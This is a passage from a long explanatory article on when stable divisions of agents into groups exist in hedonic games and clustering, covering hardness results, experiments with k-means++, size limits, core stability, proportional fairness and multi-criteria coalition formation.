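- All the clause agents are in the same group, and the variable agents who join them there show which values have been chosen.
- Each clause agent has at least one agent in its group that stands for a value satisfying the clause. Otherwise the group would contain all the agents that contradict the clause, which are far from the clause agent, and it would want to leave.

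A stable division therefore gives a solution to the puzzle, and any solution gives a stable division, provided n is at least 160. A quick way to tell whether a stable division exists would also be a quick way to solve the puzzle.

Adding the same large number to every distance makes this construction satisfy the triangle inequality, whatever the original distances were. A detour through a third agent then includes that number twice and the direct route only once, so the detour cannot be shorter. Every average rises by the same amount, so the agents' preferences stay the same. But each gain becomes smaller as a percentage, which is one reason approximate stability is easier to guarantee than exact stability.

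The theorem also limits what agents can achieve by moving one at a time. If they always found a stable division within a reasonable number of moves whenever one existed, a computer could simulate them to determine efficiently whether one exists. So for some sets of agents, a stable division may exist that they can't reach in a reasonable number of moves.

But NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and many cases are easier. If the agents form widely separated groups, that division is stable. Ahmadi and colleagues give a method for finding such groups when each agent is on average at least 3.73 times closer to its own group than to any other, and no group is too small. The method repeatedly joins the closest agents and small groups, then tries the ways of combining the results. Its running time can grow quickly with the number of groups.

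The hardness proof also uses agents that may not fit on a plane, so the theorem leaves open whether the question is hard for agents with exactly two attributes.

### What experiments on real data show

Ahmadi and colleagues measured how far standard clustering methods are from producing stable divisions. This is related to how often no stable division exists in practice, but their experiments did not measure that frequency.

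Their main test uses 1,000 records from Adult, a widely used census data set. They kept six numerical attributes, such as age and weekly working hours, and rescaled them to have the same spread. They ran seven clustering methods with 2 to 100 clusters, averaging the results of randomized methods over 25 runs. For each clustering, they counted the people who were closer on average to another cluster than to their own. They also recorded the worst violation, which is the largest ratio of a person's average distance from their own cluster to their average distance from another.

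The best method was k-means++, which spreads out its starting points and then repeatedly assigns each person to the nearest cluster centre. It left at most 90 of the 1,000 people unstable, with a worst violation of at most 1.4. Several other methods did much worse with many clusters. Assigning people at random to 100 clusters left 990 of them unstable, with a worst violation of 11 (the 2020 paper gives 4 for the same comparison). The pattern was similar in data sets on drug use (1,885 people) and liver disease (579 people), and with two other distance measures.

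However, Ahmadi and colleagues prove that k-means++ and two of the other methods can violate stability by an arbitrarily large amount on data designed to make them fail.

They also tried to repair unstable clusterings by moving one unstable person at a time to the closest cluster. This usually worked for only a few people before a move made someone else unstable. In an example with 12 points, k-means leaves two points unstable, and moving one of them stabilizes it but makes others unstable. Similarly, among the five agents, C's departure gives D a reason to leave. These failed repairs do not prove that the real data have no stable division, because a longer series of moves or a different starting point might lead to one.

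Experiments with a single attribute show why the number of unstable people says little about whether a stable division exists. Kleindessner and colleagues sorted 1,000 people from a German data set by the amount of credit they had taken out. A stable division must exist here, because the people are on a line. The researchers compared k-means++ with a simple split into clusters of equal size and with a method designed to find a stable division:

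| Method | Unstable people, 5 clusters | Unstable people, 50 clusters | Worst violation, 50 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-sized clusters | 105 | 101 | 2.6 |
| k-means++ (average of 100 runs) | 0.79 | 11.04 | 1.15 |
| Method designed for stability | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

With 50 clusters, k-means++ left about 11 people unstable even though a stable division existed. The method, rather than the data, might likewise explain the 90 unstable people in the Adult data. With six attributes, however, a stable division is not guaranteed to exist, and checking every possible division of 1,000 people is infeasible.

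None of these experiments therefore estimates how often no stable division exists. The five-agent example shows only that the share of placements with no stable division is above zero. For small numbers of agents, this share would be easy to estimate by placing the agents at random many times and testing every division.

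## How does the number of groups allowed affect stability?

The five agents A to E have no stable division into two groups, but they would have one if a third group were allowed. More generally, a stable division exists whenever the limit m on the number of groups is at least the number of kinds of agent, where agents of the same kind match on every attribute. Each kind can then have its own group, so every agent has zero dissatisfaction and no reason to move, however many attributes there are.

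The agents may still settle on a worse division. In the earlier example with the groups {0, 0}, {0, 0} and {6, 6, 10, 10}, there are three kinds of agent and three groups, yet the division is stable with four agents dissatisfied. Every dissatisfied agent can be sure of finding an empty group only when as many groups are allowed as there are agents.

Milchtaich and Winter assume for convenience that all m groups have members, but note that their results also hold if some are empty, so m can be either the maximum number of groups or the exact number. Under the average-distance rule, any dissatisfied agent would move to an empty group, and an agent who is already alone never wants to leave.

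### From one group to five

Checking every division of the five agents at each limit gives the following results:

| Groups allowed | A stable division | Why nobody moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {A, B, C, D, E} | There is no other group |
| 2 | None | In all 16 divisions, at least one agent wants to move |
| 3 | {A, B}, {C, D}, {E} | Each paired agent is about 47 from its partner and at least 69.9 from any other group |
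| 4 | {A}, {B}, {E}, {C, D} | C is 46.5 from D and 57.0 from B, its next-best choice, and D has no closer alternative |
| 5 | {A}, {B}, {C}, {D}, {E} | Everyone has zero dissatisfaction |

A stable grouping exists when one or three groups are allowed, but not when two are. The single group is stable only because its members have no other group to join. Each member's average distance from the others is between 71 and 96, far more than the distances within the pairs when there are three groups.

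Any set of n agents has a stable division when the limit is one, n − 1 or n groups. With n − 1 groups, the division that puts the two closest agents together and leaves everyone else alone is stable, as in the earlier case of three agents and two groups. A stable division can therefore be missing only if the limit is between 2 and n − 2, which for four agents means a limit of two.

The published counterexamples for agents on a plane, from Milchtaich and Winter and from Ahmadi and colleagues, both use two groups. Adding a sixth agent, F, at least 1,000 away from the other five gives a counterexample for three groups. Any agent that shares a group with F can cut its average distance from at least 333 to at most 115 by moving to one of the other two groups. F must therefore be alone in any stable division. The original five agents must then divide into the two remaining groups, and no such division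 is stable.

If at most two groups are allowed, these six agents have a stable division, {A, B, C, D, E} and {F}. If three are allowed, they have none, but with four, the division {A, B}, {C, D}, {E} and {F} is stable. Each additional agent, placed much farther away than the last, takes up one more group. So for any limit of two or more groups, there are arrangements of enough agents that have no stable division.

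Aamand and colleagues prove that, for any number of groups, there is an approximately stable division, in which no agent could cut its dissatisfaction by more than a fixed factor by moving to another group. The factor does not depend on the number of agents or groups.

Approximate stability may be easy to achieve when the groups are few and large. Suppose the agents form a network, and the distance between two agents is the number of links on the shortest path between them. Aamand and colleagues show that a random division of n agents into k groups is then also approximately stable, provided k is at most about √n/log n. Random groups that large look much the same to each agent, so an agent has little to gain by switching.

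### Limiting the size of groups instead

A limit on how many groups can exist is easy to confuse with a limit on how large each one can be. Bullinger, Dunajski and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Deviation Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games with Constrained Coalition Sizes*, give the exact relation between them. If every group must have between λ and μ members, then n agents can form k groups exactly when

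$$k\lambda \le n \le k\mu$$

One of their examples is a hiking expedition that requires groups of four to seven. Twenty hikers can form three, four or five such groups. A maximum size sets a minimum number of groups, and a minimum size sets a maximum number. Some numbers of agents cannot be divided into groups of the required size. For example, eight people cannot form groups of five to seven.

A cap on the number of groups and a maximum group size constrain agents with opposite preferences. Agents who dislike difference would happily be alone, so the cap forces them together but the maximum size doesn't affect them. Agents who value company and dislike nobody would all join one group, so only the maximum size affects them, by forcing them apart.

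When groups have a minimum size, stability can depend on whether an agent may leave a group that would then be too small. For example, if groups must have two to four members, the five agents on the plane must split into a pair and a trio. In {A, B, C} and {D, E}, only D wants to move, which would leave E alone. This division is stable if the rules forbid the move. If they allow it, all ten ways of forming a pair and a trio are unstable.

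Bullinger and colleagues extend Bogomolnaia and Jackson's result to groups with size limits. The result concerns agents who judge a group by adding up the values they place on its other members, where any two agents place the same value on each other. Each agent moves alone, and the group it joins must stay within the limits. If the group it leaves must also not become too small, a Nash-stable division exists whenever some division meets the limits.

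The proof starts from the division with the highest total value, W, summed over all agents. Suppose agent i moves. Its old groupmates together lose exactly the value that i gives up, and its new groupmates together gain exactly the value that i obtains. If u_i is the value i places on its group, then

$$W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}} = 2\,\big(u_{i,\text{after}} - u_{i,\text{before}}\big)$$

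So any move that benefits i would raise the total, which is impossible because the total is already as high as the limits permit. With averaging, an agent can gain from a move that doesn't raise the total, as D did in the five-agent cycle.

The argument also fails if an agent may leave behind a group that is too small, because the move can then lead to a division that breaks the size limits and has a higher total than any division within them. For example, four agents who must form groups of two or three can only form two pairs. Suppose one popular agent and each of the others value each other at 1, and all other values are 0. Either member of the pair without the popular agent would gain by joining the other pair, and nobody would object, since the partner left behind places no value on the one who moves. So no allowed division is stable, even if both the old group and the new one can veto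 a move.

Bullinger and colleagues generalise this example to a minimum size of λ by using 2λ agents. This works only if the maximum size, μ, is below 2λ, since otherwise all the agents could share one group. When μ is 2λ or more, using μ + 1 agents has the same effect, because they cannot all fit in one group and the popular agent's group can never be full.

If agents value each other unequally, protecting the minimum size is no longer enough to guarantee stability. For example, five agents might sit in a ring, each caring only about being grouped with the next one clockwise. If groups must have two or three members, the agents must split into a pair and a trio. Someone in the trio always has its favourite in the pair, and can join without making the trio too small or making either member of the pair worse off. The move creates a new trio with the same problem, so no grouping is stable.

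What survives is the weakest test, under which an agent moves only if nobody in either group loses by it. Each such move raises the total value, so a division with the highest total is stable. The results for moves by one agent at a time are as follows, assuming that some division fits the limits:

| Size limits | May a mover leave too small a group? | Equal mutual values | Unequal values |
|---|---|---|---|
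| Maximum only | The question does not arise | Nash-stable division exists | Only the weakest test always has a stable division, with one exception |
| Minimum of two or more, larger maximum | No | Nash-stable division exists | Only the weakest test always has a stable division |
| Minimum of two or more, larger maximum | Yes | Even the weakest test can fail | Even the weakest test can fail |

If groups can have at most two members and an agent's current partner can veto its departure, a stable division into pairs and single agents always exists. Bullinger and colleagues give a simple way to find one. The agents take turns, and each one who is still free picks its favourite among the free agents it likes. Those who choose have no better option left, and those who were chosen cannot leave because their partners like them. If the size limit is three or more, deciding whether a stable division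 exists under this veto rule is NP-hard. For Nash and individual stability, the same decision is NP-hard with any limit of two or more.

### When several agents can move within a size limit

A maximum size can also prevent stability when agents may leave together. In *Coalition Formation with Bounded Coalition Size*, Levinger, Hazon and colleagues (2024) consider travellers who share vehicles of limited capacity and want to ride with their friends. Friendship is mutual and nobody minds riding with strangers, so they would all travel together if a vehicle were large enough.

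If travellers care only about how many friends are in their vehicle, a core-stable division always exists for vehicles with three seats. Levinger and colleagues could not determine whether this holds for larger vehicles, but a simple search method found a core-stable division in every one of more than 100 million simulated games. This is good evidence that games without one are rare, though a simulation can miss cases that need a special pattern of friendships.

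If some friendships count for more than others, a core-stable division may not exist even when vehicles have three seats. One always exists when they have two seats. The step-by-step construction of Sönmez and colleagues produces it by putting the two people with the strongest friendship together, then the strongest pair among those who remain, and so on.

Levinger and colleagues also consider departures that make at least one of the people leaving better off and none of them worse off. In some games, every division allows such a departure. But if the people left behind can veto a departure that makes them worse off, a stable division always exists. Every permitted departure then raises the total value of the friendships within vehicles, and that total cannot rise forever.

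### Fixing both the number and the size

Some problems fix the number of groups and require them to be nearly equal in size. *Partitioning Friends Fairly* (Li, Micha and colleagues) gives the example of dividing volunteers among k campus tours when they want to be with their friends. Group sizes may differ by at most one, and any breakaway group must have one of the permitted sizes.

With three or more groups, there may be no core-stable division. A counterexample is a ring of k + 1 people, each friends with their two neighbours, who must be divided into k non-empty groups. One group must have two members and the others one each. If the two people in the pair are friends, two neighbours elsewhere in the ring are each alone and would gain by forming a pair. Otherwise, either member of the pair would gain by pairing with a neighbour, who is alone and would also gain. With three groups and four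 people numbered in order around the ring, if 1 and 2 are together, 3 and 4 would rather be together too.

This counterexample depends on the number of people not being divisible by k. People in it can also break away even if the rest can no longer form the required number of groups, much as a mover in the earlier examples could leave too small a group behind. Li and colleagues leave open whether a core-stable division always exists when the number of people is divisible by k.

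The case of two groups is also open, but an approximate result is known: in some division, no permitted breakaway group would give every member more than twice as many friends as before. The division that separates the fewest pairs of friends has this property. If a breakaway group more than doubled every member's number of friends, its members would gain more friendships with people from the other group than they would lose with people left behind. Forming that group would then separate fewer pairs of friends than the original division, which contradicts the choice of that division.

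The guarantee weakens as the number of groups grows. For k groups and at least k² + k people, Li and colleagues replace the factor of 2 with 2k − 1, which is 5 for three groups and 19 for ten. They suspect that no method can do much better, but have not proved it.

Moves by a single agent can also make a division unstable here. There is not always a nearly equal division in which no agent has more friends in another group than in its own. In the example of four agents with one popular member, splitting into two pairs leaves both agents outside the popular agent's pair with a friend in the other group and none in their own.

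### When a group can refuse new members

A rule can control who enters groups instead of how many groups there are. *Formation of Segregated and Integrated Groups* (Watts, 2004) fixes the number of groups and requires a strict majority of a group's members to approve a newcomer. Members approve only if they would gain. Examples are sports teams and university departments that vote on new colleagues. Individual stability, by contrast, lets a newcomer in unless some member would lose.

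Each agent in the model has a quality level, such as academic ability, and does not seek out similar agents. In one version, every agent wants to be in the group with the highest average quality. If agents could join any group freely, there would be no stable division even with two agents of different quality and two groups, because the weaker agent would join the stronger one, and the stronger one would then leave for the empty group.

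Watts proves that when a group's members must approve anyone who joins, a stable division exists for any number of groups. The best agents form the first group, those at the next quality level form the second, and so on, with everyone left over in the last group. No agent wants to move down, and those who want to move up are refused because they would lower the average quality of the group they joined.

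Adding a group does not remove stability in this model, but it can change which agents end up together. Watts gives an example with six agents of quality 10, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, who start in the stable groups {10, 5, 4} and {3, 2, 1}. When a third, empty group becomes available, the agent of quality 3 moves there first, because its own quality is above its group's average of 2. The agent of quality 10 then joins it, because their average of 6.5 is slightly higher than its current group's average of 6.33. The result is {10, 3}, {5, 4} and {2, 1}, which is stable because the agents in {10, 3} refuse everyone else.

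The extra group has made four of the six agents worse off. For example, the agents at 5 and 4 are now in a group with an average quality of 4.5, down from 6.33. The outcome also depends on who moves first. If the agent at 10 had taken the empty place, it would have refused to let anyone join it, and {10}, {5, 4} and {3, 2, 1} would have been stable.

In the other version of the model, agents want to rank as high as possible within their own group. A stable division again exists for any number of groups. If the agents are sorted by quality into groups of equal size, those below the top of their group would like to move to a weaker one, but its members refuse because the newcomer would outrank them. In this version, however, adding an empty group can set off an endless cycle of moves.

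Letting members refuse newcomers also makes the five-agent example on the plane stable without a third group. In {A, B} and {C, D, E}, only C wants to move. Its arrival would raise A's average distance from 47.0 to 64.9 and B's from 47.0 to 52.0, so both would refuse it. That keeps C out whether the rule goes by majority or gives each member a veto, so the division is individually stable.

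## What changes when agents can leave together?

A division that is stable when agents move one at a time can still break up when several move together, even if the agents differ in only one attribute. Milchtaich and Winter prove this with agents placed on a line, with 3s agents at −2, 8s at 1/8, 2s at 1 and s at 5, where s is any whole number. They adapted this from their example of agents with unequal influence, replacing each agent of weight w with w identical agents of equal influence.

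### Crowds that move as a block

Suppose the agents use the average-distance rule and can form two groups. If s is large, exactly three divisions are stable against single moves, and each of them splits the line between two crowds. (Milchtaich and Winter again count each one twice.) In each division, one crowd would gain by moving to the other group together. For very large s, the average distances are:

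| Division | Crowd that gains | If it stays | If one agent moves alone | If the crowd moves together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {−2}, {1/8, 1, 5} | 1/8 | 0.602 | 2.125 | 0.580 |
| {−2, 1/8}, {1, 5} | 1 | 1.333 | 1.455 | 1.231 |
| {−2, 1/8, 1}, {5} | −2 | 1.769 | 7.000 | 1.750 |

An agent at 1/8 that moves alone to join the agents at −2 is 2.125 away from all of them. If all 8s agents at 1/8 move together, each still has 8s − 1 groupmates at its own position. Each has 3s other groupmates whether the crowd stays or moves, and their average distance is 2.208 if it stays and 2.125 if it moves.

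The first two moves in the table each lead to the next division. The third leads to {1/8, 1} and {−2, 5}, where the agents at 5 would rather be in the other group because its members are 4.7 away on average, compared with 5.25 in their own. If they move one at a time, the first division returns.

The third gain exists only if s is at least 17, which means at least 238 agents. With exactly 238, the move works only if all 51 agents at −2 take part. In the crowd at 1/8, 129 of the 136 agents must take part, but in the crowd at 1, only 15 of the 34 must. So some of these moves require almost perfect coordination. However, the example works for any s if agents take account of their own effect on the group's average.

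Agents that move together may not stay together. A weaker test, coalition-proofness, therefore counts a joint move only if no subset of the movers would then gain by moving again. Milchtaich and Winter note that all three divisions fail this test too. The joint moves still count because an agent that went back would leave behind companions at its own position.

These joint moves always make at least one agent worse off, because the three divisions are weakly Pareto efficient. For example, when the agents at 1/8 move, the average distance for the agents at −2 rises from 0 to 1.545.

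### Breaking away to form a new group

The crowds above move to a group that already exists, but the core test requires a new group, which is a problem if all m places are taken. Caragiannis, Micha and Shah (2024), in *Proportional Fairness in Non-Centroid Clustering*, solve this by giving each set of agents a right to form a group in proportion to its size, so a set may break away if it has at least n/m of the n agents. The test ignores where the other agents go and whether they end up worse off.

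One application is federated learning, in which the members of each group train a model together. Each member wants the model to work well on its own data, so it wants partners with similar data.

The size requirement makes the four crowds easier to satisfy. The 8s agents at 1/8 are more than half of the total, so they can form a group with no dissatisfaction. The other 6s agents are too few to break away without them. The division {1/8} and {−2, 1, 5} is therefore core-stable, although any agent at 1 would gain by moving alone to the other group.

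Other agents on a line have no core-stable division at all. In Caragiannis and colleagues' example there are two groups and an even number of agents above 24. With 26 agents, one is at 0, 12 are at 2, 12 are at 3, and the last is so far away that anyone would prefer a group without it. A breakaway set needs 13 members, so each crowd is one short and has to recruit an outsider. This can lead to the following cycle:

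| Division | Who leaves together | What they gain |
|---|---|---|
| The agent at 0 with the crowd at 2; the distant agent with the crowd at 3 | The crowd at 2 and one agent at 3 | The crowd's average distance falls from 0.167 to 0.083, and the agent at 3 escapes the distant agent |
| The crowd at 2 with one agent at 3; the distant agent with everyone else | The crowd at 3 and the agent at 0 | The agent at 3 in the first group goes from 1 to 0.25, and the rest escape the distant agent |
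| The agent at 0 with the crowd at 3; the distant agent with the crowd at 2 | The crowd at 2 and the agent at 0 | The agent at 0 goes from 3 to 2, and the crowd escapes the distant agent |

The last departure restores the first division. The remaining divisions are unstable too. If the distant agent has 13 or more companions, 13 of them can leave together. If it is alone, no single agent wants to move, but the agent at 0 and the crowd at 2 would gain by leaving the crowd at 3. (Caragiannis and colleagues count the agent itself when they average, which changes the figures slightly but not the result.)

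Since exact stability can fail, they look for the smallest factor α for which an approximate version is possible. A division is in the α-core if no set S with at least n/m members satisfies

$$\alpha \cdot d_i(S) < d_i(G_i) \quad \text{for every } i \in S$$

where G_i is agent i's present group. In other words, no permitted set can cut the dissatisfaction of every member by more than a factor of α.

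The Greedy Capture method builds one group at a time. Among the agents not yet placed, it finds the smallest circle that is centred on one of them and contains n/m of them (rounded up). Those agents become a group. The method repeats this until too few agents are left to fill another group, and the remaining agents form the last one.

In any set that might break away, the member whom the method placed first is at most 2R from its groupmates, where R is the radius of its circle. The breakaway set must contain someone at least R away from this member, because otherwise a smaller circle around it would have captured n/m members of the set earlier. If agents care only about their farthest groupmate, breaking away can therefore at most halve this member's dissatisfaction, so the division is in the 2-core.

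Averaging weakens the guarantee. The breakaway set might contain just one agent at distance R, with everyone else at the member's own position, so the average could be tiny. The guaranteed factor is then

$$2\lceil n/m \rceil - 3$$

which is 47 for 100 agents and four groups. Caragiannis and colleagues show that this is close to the worst the method can do, but another method might do better. The only limit they prove is that some sets of agents have no division with a factor below (1 + √3)/2, about 1.366. They leave open whether a factor exists that does not grow with the size of the groups.

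The guarantee improves much more if breakaway sets must be somewhat larger. If a set needs δ times n/m members, for some δ above 1, Greedy Capture guarantees a factor of 2δ/(δ − 1) under the average rule, regardless of the number of agents. Doubling the required size gives a factor of 4, and raising it by half gives 6.

Another option is a weaker test, fully justified representation, which counts a breakaway as a violation only if every member would end up less dissatisfied than even the least dissatisfied member was before. A division that passes always exists, even if preferences have no structure. One can build it by repeatedly choosing, from the remaining agents, the group of at least n/m whose most dissatisfied member is best off. When the first member of any breakaway set was placed, the whole set was still available, so that member is already no worse off than the set's worst-off member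 would be after leaving. For the core, no finite approximation factor can be guaranteed when preferences have no structure.

Caragiannis and colleagues also compared Greedy Capture with two standard clustering methods, k-means++ and k-medoids, on census records, diabetes patients and measurements of iris flowers. For the census and diabetes data, they drew samples of 100 people and averaged the results over 40 runs. Greedy Capture came much closer than the other methods to passing both tests, under the average rule and the farthest-member rule alike. Its scores on the usual measures of how tight clusters are were less than twice those of the other methods.

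### Caring only about the farthest member

When agents on a line care only about their farthest groupmate, a core-stable division always exists. Caragiannis and colleagues find one by repeatedly grouping the n/m neighbouring agents (rounded up) who span the shortest stretch of the line. If a set of agents wants to break away, the first of them to be placed in a group can gain only if one end of the set lies inside the stretch that group occupies. The agent at that end is then in the same group, and would gain nothing by leaving because the breakaway set spans at least as much of the line as the group does.

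With distances in general, Caragiannis and colleagues could not tell whether the core might be empty. Bredereck, Deltl and colleagues (2025), in *The Core in Max-Loss Non-Centroid Clustering Can Be Empty*, settled the question with an example that works for any number of groups from three upwards. In its smallest version, nine agents form three groups, so a breakaway set needs three members. Two agents are at P, one is at Q and two are at R. Agents x, y and z are elsewhere, and w is very far from everyone. The important distances are powers of 2^(1/5), which is about 1.149:

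| x to Q, x to y | x to P | z to P | z to R | y to R | y to Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.149 | 1.320 | 1.516 | 1.741 | 2 |

Each departure leaves someone without a place, since only three groups can exist. If those agents end up with w, the divisions can follow one another like this:

| Division | Who leaves together | Who gains least | Farthest groupmate before | Farthest groupmate after |
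|---|---|---|---|---|
| {P, P, x}, {R, R, z}, {Q, y, w} | Q, x, y | x | 1.149 | 1 |
| {Q, x, y}, {R, R, z}, {P, P, w} | P, P, z | z | 1.516 | 1.320 |
| {P, P, z}, {Q, x, y}, {R, R, w} | R, R, y | y | 2 | 1.741 |
| {R, R, y}, {P, P, z}, {Q, x, w} | P, P, x | P | 1.320 | 1.149 |
| {R, R, y}, {P, P, x}, {Q, z, w} | R, R, z | R | 1.741 | 1.516 |

The last departure restores the first division. In every row, even the agent who gains least cuts its dissatisfaction by a factor of 1.149. Bredereck and colleagues also check the other divisions and prove that no division is in the α-core for any α below 2^(1/5). Some division is in the α-core for α = 2^(1/5), so this example cannot yield a stronger result.

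No points on a plane have these distances, but a computer search found positions on a plane for nine agents that give a factor of 1.138. Two agents are at P (1, 0), one is at Q (0.045, 0.877), two are at R (0.214, −1.980), and the other four are x at (0, 0), y at (−0.526, −0.703), z at (1.187, −1.123) and w at (10, 10). Text copies of the paper lack the minus sign before 0.703, which would put y at (−0.526, 0.703) and make the division {Q, x, y}, {P, P, z} and {R, R, w} core-stable.

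Combined with the earlier results on single moves, this gives the following picture, where "together" means in a set of at least n/m agents that forms its own group:

| How agents judge a group | How they can leave | One attribute | Two attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance | Alone | Stable division always exists | May not exist |
| Average distance | Together | May not exist | May not exist |
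| Farthest member | Alone | Always exists | Always exists |
| Farthest member | Together | Always exists | May not exist with three or more groups |

The second attribute reduces stability under both rules, but under the farthest-member rule it does so only when agents can leave together. Bredereck and colleagues' results do not cover the case of two groups.

The failure is also limited, since Greedy Capture guarantees a factor of 2 here. *Improved Lower Bounds for Proportionally Fair Clustering* (Cookson, Deltl and Oh, 2026) still gives 1.149 and 2 as the best known lower and upper bounds for general distances.

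### Groups with a centre

In some settings each group has a centre, such as the school its members attend or the model they train. If agents care only about their distance to the nearest centre, newcomers do no harm, so everyone can use the centre they like best. A set of at least n/m agents can break away if a new centre would be closer to all of them. Chen and colleagues proved in 2019 that the existing centres can always be chosen so that no set that large can bring all its members closer by a factor of more than 1 + √2, about 2.414. In some cases, no choice of centres achieves a factor below 2.

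Cookson, Deltl and Oh raised the lower figure to 2.1508, the first improvement for general distances in seven years. They used a computer to search for bad cases of a simpler problem, in which one centre serves everyone and any strict majority can replace it. They also proved that enough copies of such a case, placed far apart, produce an equally bad case under the n/m rule.

Agents may care about both their group's centre and its other members. A student assigned to a class project, for example, may care about the topic and their teammates. Cookson, Shah and Yu (2025), in *Unifying Proportional Fairness in Centroid and Non-Centroid Clustering*, add an agent's distance from the centre to its distance from the farthest member of its group. The two distances can use different measures, since close friends may disagree about topics. Agents who leave together also choose a new centre.

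A division in the 3-core always exists. The method for finding one first builds tight groups, then lets an agent switch to another group only if this would not push any original member's dissatisfaction above 1.5 times the highest level in that group before the switch. Finding the tight groups exactly is NP-hard, but a fast version of the method guarantees a factor of about 6.46. No method can guarantee a factor below 2, a bound that carries over from the case of centres alone, as does the new bound of 2.1508.

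A division that does well on the sum may still do badly on one of its parts. For any fixed factor, Cookson, Shah and Yu give an example in which no division comes within that factor of both the core for centres and the core for companions. Six agents, to be divided into three groups, form two trios extremely far apart. Each trio has a close pair and a third member much farther away, and increasing the ratio of these distances rules out larger factors. To satisfy agents who care about companions, each pair must have its own group, which leaves the two third members together. Their centre can be near only one of them. If agents care about centres, the other can leave with a member of the pair in its trio, by agreeing to put the new centre at that member's location.

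### How many agents need to cooperate?

The n/m rule excludes small sets of agents. With 100 agents and four groups, only sets of 25 or more count. Research on friendship networks instead tests whether a division stays stable when any set of up to two, three or more agents can leave together.

*Can Selfish Groups be Self-Enforcing?* (Ducoffe, Mazauric and Chaintreau, 2012) studies people who share information within groups. Any two people are friends, enemies or neutral. Each person wants as many friends as possible in their group and will not be in a group with an enemy. People can leave together without anyone's consent, but they must all join the same existing group or start a new one together. There can be any number of groups.

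Under these rules, some division is always stable against single moves and moves by pairs, but there may be none that is also stable against trios. Counting the friendships within groups shows why pairs are easier. If several people move together, this total changes by

$$\text{the sum of the movers' gains} \;-\; \text{the friendships between movers who were in different groups}$$

The subtraction is necessary because such a friendship counts as a gain for both friends but adds only one to the total. Each mover gains at least one friend, so a pair gains at least two and has at most one friendship to subtract. The total therefore rises with every move, and the moves must end. For three mutual friends from three different groups, the gains may add up to three and the subtraction is also three, so the total can stay the same and the argument no longer works. Ducoffe and colleagues construct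 a network in which departures by up to three people never end, which shows that the result itself fails for trios, not just this proof. A later paper, *Non-existence of stable social groups in information-driven networks*, reports that a division stable against trios may not exist.

Even pairs can prevent stability if some friendships are worth more than others. Ducoffe and colleagues give an example with friendships worth 2, 3 or 4, in which some person or pair would gain by moving from any division. The subtraction for a pair can now be as large as 4, which may outweigh what the two gain.

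Removing neutral relationships has the opposite effect. Kleinberg and Ligett had shown that if any two people are either friends or enemies, some division is stable against sets of every size. The members of a group are then all friends, so each person wants the largest group they can get. Any set that moves ends up in a group larger than any its members left. If the group sizes are listed from largest to smallest, the first number that changes always rises, so the moves must end.

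But the moves may take a very long time to end. Ducoffe and colleagues prove that the number of moves can grow faster than any fixed power of the number of people if sets of up to four can move together, but not if the limit is three. They also show that the guarantee no longer holds if people can belong to two groups at once. There may then be no arrangement that is stable against trios, even without neutral relationships.

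Stability against larger sets, where possible, can benefit the people involved. In one of Ducoffe and colleagues' illustrations, everyone has two friends in their group. Four people who are all friends with one another then leave to form their own group, where each has three friends. If only three of them left, each would still have two. The move makes the people left behind worse off. But Ducoffe and colleagues find that ruling out profitable moves by small sets, as well as by individuals, significantly improves the worst total that a stable division can have.

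## What if agents weigh the same attributes differently?

The agents on a plane care about who is in their group, and they all weigh the two attributes the same way. Agents may instead care about what a group achieves, such as how fast and how accurately it works. They can then agree about every group's results and still disagree about which group is best. This disagreement can rule out a stable partition even when any number of groups may form.

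Igarashi and Roijers model such agents with the multi-criteria coalition formation game, which the survey *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) describes. Each possible group G has a vector of results s(G), with one number for each criterion, and every member receives the same vector. Each agent has its own utility function that turns the vector into a single value. In the simplest case, the function is the weighted sum described earlier, with weights that add up to 1.

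The survey illustrates such trade-offs with two commuters. If they share a taxi, each pays 10 and travels for 10 units of time. The train costs each of them 5 and takes 30 units of time. A commuter who weighs cost and time equally prefers the taxi, since the weighted total is 10 for the taxi and 17.5 for the train. A commuter who puts a weight of 0.9 on cost and 0.1 on time prefers the train, because its total drops to 7.5 while the taxi's stays at 10. The preference changes when the weight on cost is 0.8.

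### The guarantee with one criterion

If speed is the only criterion and everyone prefers a faster group, all agents rank groups in the same order. This ranking satisfies the condition of Sönmez and colleagues, because every set of agents contains a group whose members all like it best. Forming the fastest possible group first, then the fastest among the remaining agents, and so on, therefore gives a core-stable partition. Pycia (2010), in *Stability and Preference Alignment in Matching and Coalition Formation*, credits this argument to Farrell and Scotchmer, who applied it in 1988 to partnerships that share their output equally.

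Caskurlu and Kizilkaya (2022), in *On Hedonic Games with Common Ranking Property*, prove that some partition is core-stable, individually stable and Pareto optimal (no other partition would help one agent without hurting another). To prove this, they list the agents' values for each partition from highest to lowest, compare two partitions by the first entry that differs, and pick the partition with the best list.

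To see why this partition is core-stable, suppose a set of agents could break away and all gain. Some agents left behind may lose. Take the loser who had the highest value. One of its groupmates left, and that groupmate started with the same value and now has a higher one. No agent that started above this value has lost. The new list is therefore better than the old one, which contradicts the choice of the best list.

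Nash stability can fail even with one criterion. In an example from Caskurlu and Kizilkaya, agent 1 gets a payoff of 1 alone, agent 2 gets 3 alone, and each gets 2 if they are together. Neither partition is Nash-stable, because agent 1 gains by joining agent 2 when they are apart, and agent 2 gains by leaving when they are together.

Core stability can also reduce the agents' total value. Suppose ten agents would each get 1 in a group of all ten, while agent 1 would get 1.01 alone and every other group is worth nothing. Agent 1 must be alone in any core-stable partition, so the total value falls from 10 to 1.01. Caskurlu and Kizilkaya prove that with n agents, the highest possible total can be up to n times the total in a core-stable partition. The bound is the same for the best and worst core-stable partitions.

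Given a list of the groups worth forming and their values, a core-stable and individually stable partition is easy to find. Finding one that is also Pareto optimal is NP-hard, even if groups have at most three members, but an efficient method exists for groups of at most two.

These results depend on the common ranking, and having a single criterion does not ensure one if members divide what the group produces. Pycia gives an example with two firms, f and g, and two workers, 1 and 2. If members share output equally, everyone ranks groups by output per member and a core-stable partition exists. Pycia also considers a rule called the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which in this example divides output in proportion to the utility each member would get from having all of it. The three groups that matter then give these shares:

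| Group | Firm's share | Worker 1's share | Worker 2's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| {g, 1, 2} | 18.6 | 13.0 | 11.4 |
| {f, 1} | 13.1 | 13.9 | – |
| {f, 2} | 13.9 | – | 11.1 |

If g employs both workers, worker 1 leaves to join f. Firm f then does better by replacing worker 1 with worker 2. But worker 2 prefers its share in the group of three, and worker 1 and g are now glad to form that group again. No partition is core-stable, even though everyone cares only about output.

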